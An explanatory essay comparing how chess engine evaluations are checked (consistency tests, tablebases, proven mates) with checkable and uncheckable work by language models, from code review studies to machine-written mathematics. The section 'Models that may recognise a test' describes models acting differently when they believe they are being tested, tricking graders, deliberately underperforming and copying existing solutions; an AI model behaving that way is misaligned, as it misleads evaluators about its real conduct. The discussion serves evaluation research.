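Leela searched 400 positions per evaluation. Stockfish searched about 81,000, the number it needed to score roughly 50% against Leela in at least 1,000 games. Both scores ran from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than 0.05 and by more than 0.5:

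| Check | Leela, over 0.05 | Leela, over 0.5 | Stockfish, over 0.05 | Stockfish, over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.03% | 25.6% | 1.1% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.01% | 11.1% | 0.8% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 25.0% | 0.9% |
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 0.09% | 7.5% | 1.8% |

The two scores often differ slightly but rarely by much. Still, 0.03% of 400,000 positions is about 120, and in those a beginner could see that the scores conflict.

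The columns for the two engines aren't directly comparable, because Leela gives a score of exactly 1 only when it finds a forced mate, while Stockfish's score can reach 1 whenever a win is likely enough. Fluri and colleagues warn that this inflates the differences between Stockfish's scores. Leela's good result on mirroring may come from its design, since AlphaZero-style networks usually take the board as input from the perspective of the player to move.

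### What an inconsistent score proves

If an engine's scores for two positions with the same true value differ by 0.5, at least one score is off by 0.25 or more. Being that far off does not necessarily mean the engine misjudged the position, because a score of 0.6 in a won position is off by 0.4 and may only reflect reasonable uncertainty.

A stricter test would round each score to the nearest result. Scores from −0.5 to 0.5 would then count as draws, so two scores would be certain to round to different results only if they differed by more than 1. Differences that large occurred in less than 0.01% of Leela's tests and at most about 0.02% of Stockfish's.

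Even then, the engine may choose a correct move in both positions. The recommended-move check comes closest to exposing a bad move. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could attack the king and force mate. The forced mate shows that Black is lost after the move, but proving that the move changed the outcome would also require showing that Black wasn't already lost.

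The checks also miss any error that an engine repeats in every orientation of the board. An engine that misjudges the Penrose position will probably misjudge its mirror image just as badly, and KataGo's weakness with circular groups doesn't depend on which corner they are in. A programmer could make an engine pass the rotation check perfectly by averaging its scores over all eight orientations, but the average could still be wrong.

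Deliberate searching finds more failures than random sampling. Fluri and colleagues used a program that started from random pawnless positions, then repeatedly kept those with the largest inconsistencies and altered them slightly. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, the program found differences above 0.75 in up to 0.2% of the positions it tried, compared with 0.01% of random ones. Like the games against KataGo's adversaries, these results don't measure a normal error rate.

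### More search and the objection about budgets

More search made Leela's scores more consistent. These are the failure rates for the recommended-move check:

| Positions searched | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

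Going from 400 to 3,200 positions multiplied the work by eight and reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

A chess player objected online that these budgets are tiny and that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman at such settings. On a home computer, the player's copy of Leela found the winning move in both versions of one mirrored position after searching about 12,000 positions, which took a few seconds. One of the researchers replied that a 2021 version of Leela had a human rating of roughly 3000 when searching 100 positions and 3300 when searching 1,000, both well above any human player. The player then accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with several hundred positions.

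That answer settles whether the tests involved a superhuman player. The point about search still matters for understanding how Leela errs in tournaments, where it searches far more. The table suggests that large inconsistencies would become very rare with that much search, but it doesn't show how rare.

Engines of equal playing strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish with its older, hand-written evaluation, which needed to search about 4.1 million positions to match Leela. It failed the recommended-move test by more than 0.5 in 0.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the neural network at the same playing strength. When the older version searched only 81,000 positions, it lost this advantage. The extra search, rather than a better evaluation, seems to have made it more consistent.

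### Metamorphic testing and its replication

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. They use it when they don't know what a program's output should be but know how two outputs should be related. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) applied it to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and reported substantial inconsistencies. Besides testing mirrored positions and recommended moves, they checked that a player's position doesn't get worse when one of their pieces is replaced with a better one, such as a rook with a queen.

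That last rule has exceptions, because a queen can leave the opponent without a legal move where a rook would not, which turns a win into stalemate. An engine that scores such a position correctly would break the rule, so a tester has to prove a rule before counting violations of it as errors.

In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated the study and got nearly the same results under the original conditions, where Stockfish searched to a depth of ten half-moves. 10% of mirrored pairs failed even a loose test that allowed evaluations to differ by up to one pawn. But the positions included random set-ups and mate puzzles, and four strong players the team interviewed all called a depth of ten too low for any purpose.

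Searching to depth 20 didn't help on the original positions, where the failure rate for mirroring rose, but it helped a lot on positions from real games. In 21,000 of these from Lichess, flipping the board from left to right almost never changed the score by more than 0.3 pawns. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the scores before and after flipping always stopped disagreeing at some depth.

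Martin and colleagues also found a cause in Stockfish's code. Stockfish lists the legal moves in an arbitrary order, and flipping the board changes that order. The order affects which lines the search skips, which in turn affects the score. When they forced the same order on both boards, 95% of the differences in random positions disappeared at depth 10, but only 10% did at depth 20. They call this behaviour "a feature, not a bug" and conclude that the method isn't yet an effective way to find real faults in Stockfish.

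That conclusion is sensible for a programmer deciding what to repair. But the cause doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a score is right, because two conflicting scores can't both be right. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish at depth 20 put White 0.66 pawns ahead, but on the mirrored board it put the same side 2.17 pawns ahead. The scores agreed again from depth 25, but agreement doesn't make them correct, since in a fortress both could settle on the same wrong number.

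In the largest disagreements, Stockfish found a forced mate on one board but not on the other. This happened in more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of those from Lichess. A researcher can tell which score is wrong by checking the mate.

### Proven mates and exchanges into tablebases

A forced mate makes a position checkable no matter how many pieces it has. The proof has to give a first move for the attacker and a reply to every legal defence after that. Since version 17, Stockfish prints the whole line to checkmate when it reports a mate. That line helps a reader follow the idea, but it isn't a proof because it leaves out the other defences.

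vondele, in *matetrack*, publishes 6,554 positions with known forced mates, the longest taking 126 moves, and records how many of the mates each version of Stockfish finds. An earlier collection had contained illegal positions, one definite draw and five likely ones, so even answer keys need checking.

The change to Stockfish whose test games appear above raised this score but lowered the score on another set of proven positions. Searching a million positions for each puzzle, the new version found 3,700 of the 6,554 mates, up from 3,202. On a separate set of 280 puzzles with mates in 10 to 21 moves, it found 128, down from 165. The change passed fishtest's check that it did not weaken the engine.

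Newer versions can also score worse than much weaker ones. Uski, in *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*, gave several programs ten seconds for each of the 600 longest mates in the collection:

| Program | Mates found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 | 288 |
| Stockfish 18 | 268 |
| Stockfish 19 | 243 |
| Huntsman, a specialised mate solver | 443 |

Uski notes that Stockfish 11, which has no neural network, examined about three times as many positions per second as Stockfish 19. Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Testing* warns that success on test positions doesn't necessarily correlate with playing strength. The test was also informal, and results vary between runs when a program uses several processor cores.

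To prove that an engine's move changed the outcome, a researcher has to establish the position's value both before and after the move. Missing a mate isn't enough, because the engine may still win another way. For example, White might have a proven mate in six but play a different move, after which Black can force exchanges that lead to a drawn five-piece ending. White would have turned a win into a draw, and the proof would work even if there were 20 pieces on the board when White moved.

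Such exchanges are useful because they can reduce a larger position to one the tablebases cover. Three captures, for example, reduce ten pieces to seven. If one side can force those captures, or can reach a favourable tablebase position against every defence, its result is certain.

The positions that people can prove this way aren't a fair sample of middlegames. In a mate in five, the defender moves four times, so the proof has to cover 16 lines if the defender has two legal replies each time, and 810,000 if the defender has 30. Most short proofs therefore involve checks and captures, which leave the opponent little choice, and engines also search these lines most easily. A slow manoeuvre in a blocked position rarely has a proof of manageable size.

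Wins are also easier to prove than draws. Proving a draw requires showing that neither side can win, which is possible with perpetual check and simple fortresses but not in most balanced middlegames.

Test sets add a bias in the other direction, because composers deliberately make mate puzzles difficult. A fairer method would run a solver on ordinary game positions, with the same amount of computing for each, and keep those where it finds a proof. This would measure an engine's error rate in forcing middlegames, which could be one type of position in a larger comparison.

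### Judging a short search by a longer one

The most common shortcut is to let an engine search longer and treat its answer as correct. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (Acher and Esnault, 2016) scored 270 million positions with Stockfish at depth 20 so that researchers could study human play, and called such scores "an authoritative judgement". This is reasonable for finding the blunders of club players, who are much weaker than the engine. The Carlsen position shows the limits of using depth 20 to find an engine's own errors.

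When a short and a long search disagree about a position's value, at least one is wrong, usually the short one. But sometimes the long search is wrong. In Haque's five-piece position, Leela first chose a winning move, then switched to drawing ones as it searched longer. A researcher who used 1,600 simulations as the standard would have marked the early, correct choice as a mistake.

Agreement between the two searches is even less informative, because both use the same network. If the network gives the right move a very low probability, a longer search may barely explore it. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in Go. They added one or two pointless stones to positions from recorded games and looked for cases where a program then missed an obvious move. They used a stronger program with 800 simulations to check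 whether the stones had changed anything, but the same stones could cause that program to err too.

Their solution was to give the judging program a hint. They made it play the best move from the original position on the altered board and evaluated the result. If V is the program's first estimate of the chance of winning and V′ is the opponent's chance after the hinted move, the corrected estimate is

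max(V, 1 − V′)

For example, the program might first estimate a 40% chance of winning, then estimate only an 8% chance for the opponent after the hinted move. The corrected estimate is 92%, because a position is at least as good for a player as any position that player can move to. The estimate after the hinted move could still be wrong.

With this method, Lan and colleagues found that adding two stones could make KataGo, using 50 simulations, play a losing move in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero games they tested. Amateur players who examined the examples agreed that 90% of the moves were obviously inferior. The method works only when someone already knows a good move in a closely related position. It would help with mirrored chess boards, where a mate found on one board can be tried on the other, but not when the engine misses the mate on both.

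Using a different engine as the judge avoids some shared errors, but Leela and Stockfish share training data, which makes each a weaker check on the other.

### Comparing tablebase errors with inconsistencies

These methods allow a partial test of the main question. If endgame errors predict middlegame errors, engines that make more errors in tablebase positions should also show more inconsistencies in middlegames. Likewise, the types of position in which engines make more errors in endgames should be the types in which they show more inconsistencies in middlegames.

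Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for chess engines. The closest work is *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares the inconsistencies in language models' chess evaluations with their errors. However, it measures those errors against Stockfish's scores, so it doesn't connect inconsistencies to exact results.

Existing data allow a very rough comparison of two engines, because Sadmine et al. and Fluri et al. both tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29. When both engines searched 400 positions, Leela made fewer errors in selected four-piece endings. It also had fewer large inconsistencies in all four of the checks above. The two rankings agree, but with only two engines they would agree half the time by chance. In addition, the raw networks were almost level in five-piece endings, the studies used different strength settings, and the inflated differences in Stockfish's scores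 make Leela look better.

Comparing one engine at different search budgets would be misleading too, because more search reduces both its endgame errors and its inconsistencies.

A proper test would keep the budget fixed:

1. Collect at least 20 networks of similar strength and give each the same search budget.
2. Count each network's outcome-changing errors in seven-piece positions from real games.
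3. Run the consistency checks on the same seven-piece positions, and see whether a network errs more often where its scores conflict.
4. Run the checks on middlegames and compare the order of the networks with their order in step 2, using Kendall's τ.
5. Repeat the comparison for types of position that occur in both sets, such as those with and without queens.

Step 3 matters most because it shows whether an inconsistent score indicates a wrong move. If networks err just as often when their scores agree as when they don't, then the number of inconsistencies in middlegames is weak evidence about errors there. Fluri and colleagues have published their positions and scores, so someone could begin sorting the middlegame failures by type without running an engine.

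A clear match between the two orders would be evidence that endgame errors predict at least some middlegame errors. A poor match would be harder to interpret, because the checks can't detect errors that an engine makes consistently, and endgame errors could still predict those.

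## Checkable and uncheckable work by language models

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce some work that people can check easily and some that they can't. A computer can tell in seconds whether code passes a set of tests, but deciding whether the code is good enough to use takes an expert's time, and checking a long new proof can take experts months. Several groups have compared an easy measure with a harder judgment of the same work. Chess doesn't allow that comparison, because the endgame moves that can be checked are different from the middlegame moves that can't.

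### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) makes one such comparison. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects to the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had already done these tasks, in 1.3 hours on average. Claude couldn't see the tests that the developers had written for their solutions.

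Claude's code passed all the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts and asked whether a project could merge each one, meaning accept it as it stood. None were good enough. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. The reviewers found these faults:

| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
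| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code | 64% | 50% |

The tests were good at detecting code that didn't do its job, as the developers intended. The other faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, so the test results did little to predict them. Code that passed was closer to finished, though. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed, compared with an average of 42 minutes for all 15 attempts.

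Four passing attempts are a small sample. If half of all passing attempts were mergeable, all four would still be unmergeable about one time in 16. METR also chose tasks that came with many good tests, and it notes that such tasks may be more clearly specified than most. Tasks that are easy to check may therefore also be easier to do.

### Review by the projects' own developers

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems with tests. Four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The code came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and all but 31 pieces had passed the tests.

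The developers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the developers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the developers' reviews than on the tests.

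The two measures also improved at different times. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of problems passed rose from 51 to 60 of 95, but the developers approved hardly any more solutions, because much of the newly passing code was badly written. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number passed rose only to 63, but the quality of the code improved. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 61, almost the same as those two, but its code was substantially worse.

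Failing the tests was a much more reliable sign of whether the developers would accept the code than passing them. The developers reviewed failed code for 27 problems and found an acceptable solution to only one. The share of problems on which a model passes the tests is therefore roughly an upper limit on the share it solves well enough to merge. Chess endgames provide no such limit, because an engine can do badly in them and still play middlegames well.

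The models had one attempt at each problem and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The study tested no models from 2026, so the gap may be smaller now.

### Final answers and proofs

Many mathematics tests for language models mark only the final answer, which a program can compare with the correct one. But a right answer can come from bad reasoning. Suppose someone marks points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line and counts the regions inside. With two, three and four points, the largest possible numbers of regions are 2, 4 and 8. A solver who assumes that the number keeps doubling will correctly answer 16 for five points, but will answer 32 for six, where the correct number is 31. A test that asked only about five points would give this solver full marks.

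In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that do well on final answers can also write proofs. They gave 11 of the best models of the time the problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full written proofs. The models had impressive results in contests that don't ask for proofs, but showed substantial limitations in writing rigorous proofs.

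The gap closed quickly for contest problems. Four months later, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that three former medallists graded the proofs independently. OpenAI ran the test itself, with a new model that could reason for hours, so the result doesn't show that the 11 earlier models were better than they seemed.

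In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. It warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

One way around this is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This makes a Lean proof the closest thing in mathematics to a tablebase result. Epoch AI, a research institute, requires Lean proofs for a set of open problems it gives to models, because other ways of grading accept some wrong solutions and reject some right ones.

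### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors.

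A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). It also revised 14 other manuscripts.

Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The difference affects estimates of how many errors remain, because an audit of the whole collection might have caught similar errors, while outside experts could have read only a small part of it in a day.

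OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14, together 2.4% of the total. That figure isn't an error rate, because one mistake caused all three withdrawals, one revision only corrected a citation, and nobody has reported how many manuscripts people had checked by then.

### What the Lean proofs reveal about the other papers

Nobody can complete a Lean proof of a false statement, so the 42% of results with Lean proofs would all be correct even if the model were usually wrong. Their correctness therefore doesn't show that most of the other results are correct.

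Suppose a model produces 100 results, 20 of them wrong. Its developers pick 50 at random and try to formalise them in Lean. If they succeed with every correct result and fail with every wrong one, they get about 40 Lean proofs. The remaining 60 or so results include all 20 wrong ones, so about a third of the unverified results are wrong, compared with a fifth of the whole collection.

If e is the error rate over all the results and f is the share with Lean proofs, then

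error rate among unverified results = e / (1 − f)

With f at 42%, the unverified results have about 1.7 times the overall error rate, assuming the developers publish everything. If they drop or repair results that fail, the rest look better than the formula implies. A reader who sees only the successful Lean proofs can't tell these cases apart or work out e in any of them.

The number of failed attempts would be much more informative. In the example, 10 failures out of 50 would show the 20% error rate. Real attempts are harder to interpret, because an attempt can fail even when the proof is correct, if Lean's library lacks the definitions the proof needs or if the work would take too long.

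OpenAI doesn't appear to have said how it chose which results to formalise or how many attempts failed. If it began with the easiest ones, the Lean proofs are even weaker evidence about long arguments in fields where few people use Lean. This is the fair-sampling problem again, and for some fields it may also be a coverage problem.

The share of Lean proofs may vary by field. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his specialty. According to Infobae, only seven seemed relevant to him and just one had a Lean proof. If that means one of the thirty, number theory has a far smaller share of Lean proofs than the collection as a whole, but if it means one of the seven, chance could explain the difference.

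Experts could estimate the error rate among the unverified results by thoroughly checking 50 of them, chosen at random. If they found no errors, the true rate would probably be below about 6%. The sample should include at most one result from each family, because a single mistake can spread to several related papers, as the sign error did.

OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs, and corrections will appear as new versions while the old ones stay public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. This could eventually allow a better test, in which outsiders record predictions about the unverified results now and compare them with what happens to each paper. Papers that stay unverified for years would still be hard to interpret, because they could be wrong or just the hardest to formalise.

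Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. These would help show how often the model succeeds, since the 722 manuscripts are a selection of its successes.

Lean checks the statement as someone typed it, so a person still has to confirm that it means the same as the claim in the paper. Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. OpenAI helped formalise the proofs for an earlier batch of ten results, described in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

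### Agents that do the engineering but not the research

Machine learning research combines work that is easy to check, such as getting an experiment to run, with a question that may have no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both in the same projects. Agents are language models that can run programs and work through many steps on their own.

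The team gave agents the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the authors rejected both results. The work would have passed an evaluation that checked only whether the code ran and the experiments finished.

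Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and an author might undervalue an approach different from their own. But Kirgis and colleagues describe blind peer review, the usual alternative, as overstretched and partly random, so a paper's acceptance is weak evidence that the research is good. The original authors have at least spent months on the question they are judging.

The missing research ability can be harder to make up for than the code-quality faults in METR's studies. A developer can add missing documentation in a few minutes, but someone who receives a working experiment that doesn't address the question may have to start the research again.

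### Evidence that easy tests predict harder work

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate did carry over in one case. The model completed about half of METR's earlier benchmark tasks that take a person an hour. Its success rate on slightly longer tasks from real projects was similar at 38%, although with only 18 tasks the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 57%. METR takes this as substantial evidence that the real tasks were no harder than the benchmark tasks when both were scored by tests. The rate fell sharply when people judged the code by a stricter standard.

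Performance on hard-to-check work has improved along with performance on easy-to-check tests. In METR's 2026 study, developers approved more of the newer models' code. Their approval rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers this difference shaky. When METR left out GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

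Mathematics provides stronger evidence. Models became good at getting final answers right, then at writing contest proofs, and by October 2026 one had produced research results with Lean proofs. Early success on checkable problems was a good guide to how harder abilities would develop, but not to how good those abilities were at the time, because the early models couldn't write proofs.

As with Connect Four players at different stages of training, though, two measures can rise together for years even if one doesn't show which of two equally advanced models is better. Comparing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a more direct test, and they had a large difference in quality that the easy measure did not show.

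The gap may also persist because of how models are trained. Developers now train them partly by rewarding answers that a program can mark as right, and METR suggests that this could make them better at checkable tasks than at others. Tablebase rescoring probably has a similar effect on Leela's value estimates. METR adds that the gap might shrink if language models can learn to grade messier work well, because developers could then train on that work too.

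### Models that may recognise a test

A chess engine with its own tablebases switched off chooses its moves the same way whether or not someone else can look up the position. A language model, however, reads its instructions and may behave differently if it recognises a task as a test. For example, a coding exercise with a tidy description and an automatic grader can look quite different from an ordinary request.

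This can break the equal-rates condition even when the test tasks and the real ones are equally difficult. As an invented example, suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of tasks when it believes it is being tested and in 5% otherwise. It recognises 80% of tests, and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests:

| Setting | Calculation | Rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 80% × 1% + 20% × 5% | 1.8% |
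| Real use | 5% × 1% + 95% × 5% | 4.8% |

More tests would make the 1.8% figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 4.8%. Sorting by topic or difficulty wouldn't help either, because the difference comes from what the model believes about the tasks.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. A model that knows a program will grade its work might try to trick the grader, which it would have no reason to do with an ordinary user. An agent with no such motive can still find a shortcut that exists only because someone has already solved the task. In METR's 2025 study, several agents found the human solution online, and METR had to exclude those attempts.

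METR looked for cheating and deliberate underperformance when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. METR also asked OpenAI to fill in a checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

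That evaluation is reassuring about one possible effect of test recognition, in one model that is now more than a year old. It doesn't measure how often GPT-5 recognised tests. To find out how much recognition matters, a researcher could give a model the same tasks in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like normal work, and compare its behaviour, a control that isn't needed for chess engines.

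### Asking the model about its own work

Language models also have an advantage over engines, because a user can ask a model to explain a step, look for a flaw in its proof or identify the part it is least confident about. When Leela switches from a winning move to a drawing one, a user can see the numbers change but can't ask why.

Language models sometimes indicate their limits without being asked to. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the one Olympiad problem it didn't solve in 2025, which Scientific American described as a major step towards fixing models' tendency to make things up. A chess engine, by contrast, has to play a move in every position, including those it misjudges badly.

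The answers aren't proof, however. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results in the October collection. It called the result "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. Either model could be wrong, so someone still has to check the mathematical proof. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also recognise when it is being interviewed, and answer differently.

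Questioning a model is most useful when it produces something people can check independently. If a model reports that a step in a proof fails, it can give a counterexample for a person to work through. If it reports that the proof is correct, a developer can ask for a version in Lean. A chess engine can also give people something to check when it reports a forced mate, but not when it scores an ordinary middlegame as slightly better for White.
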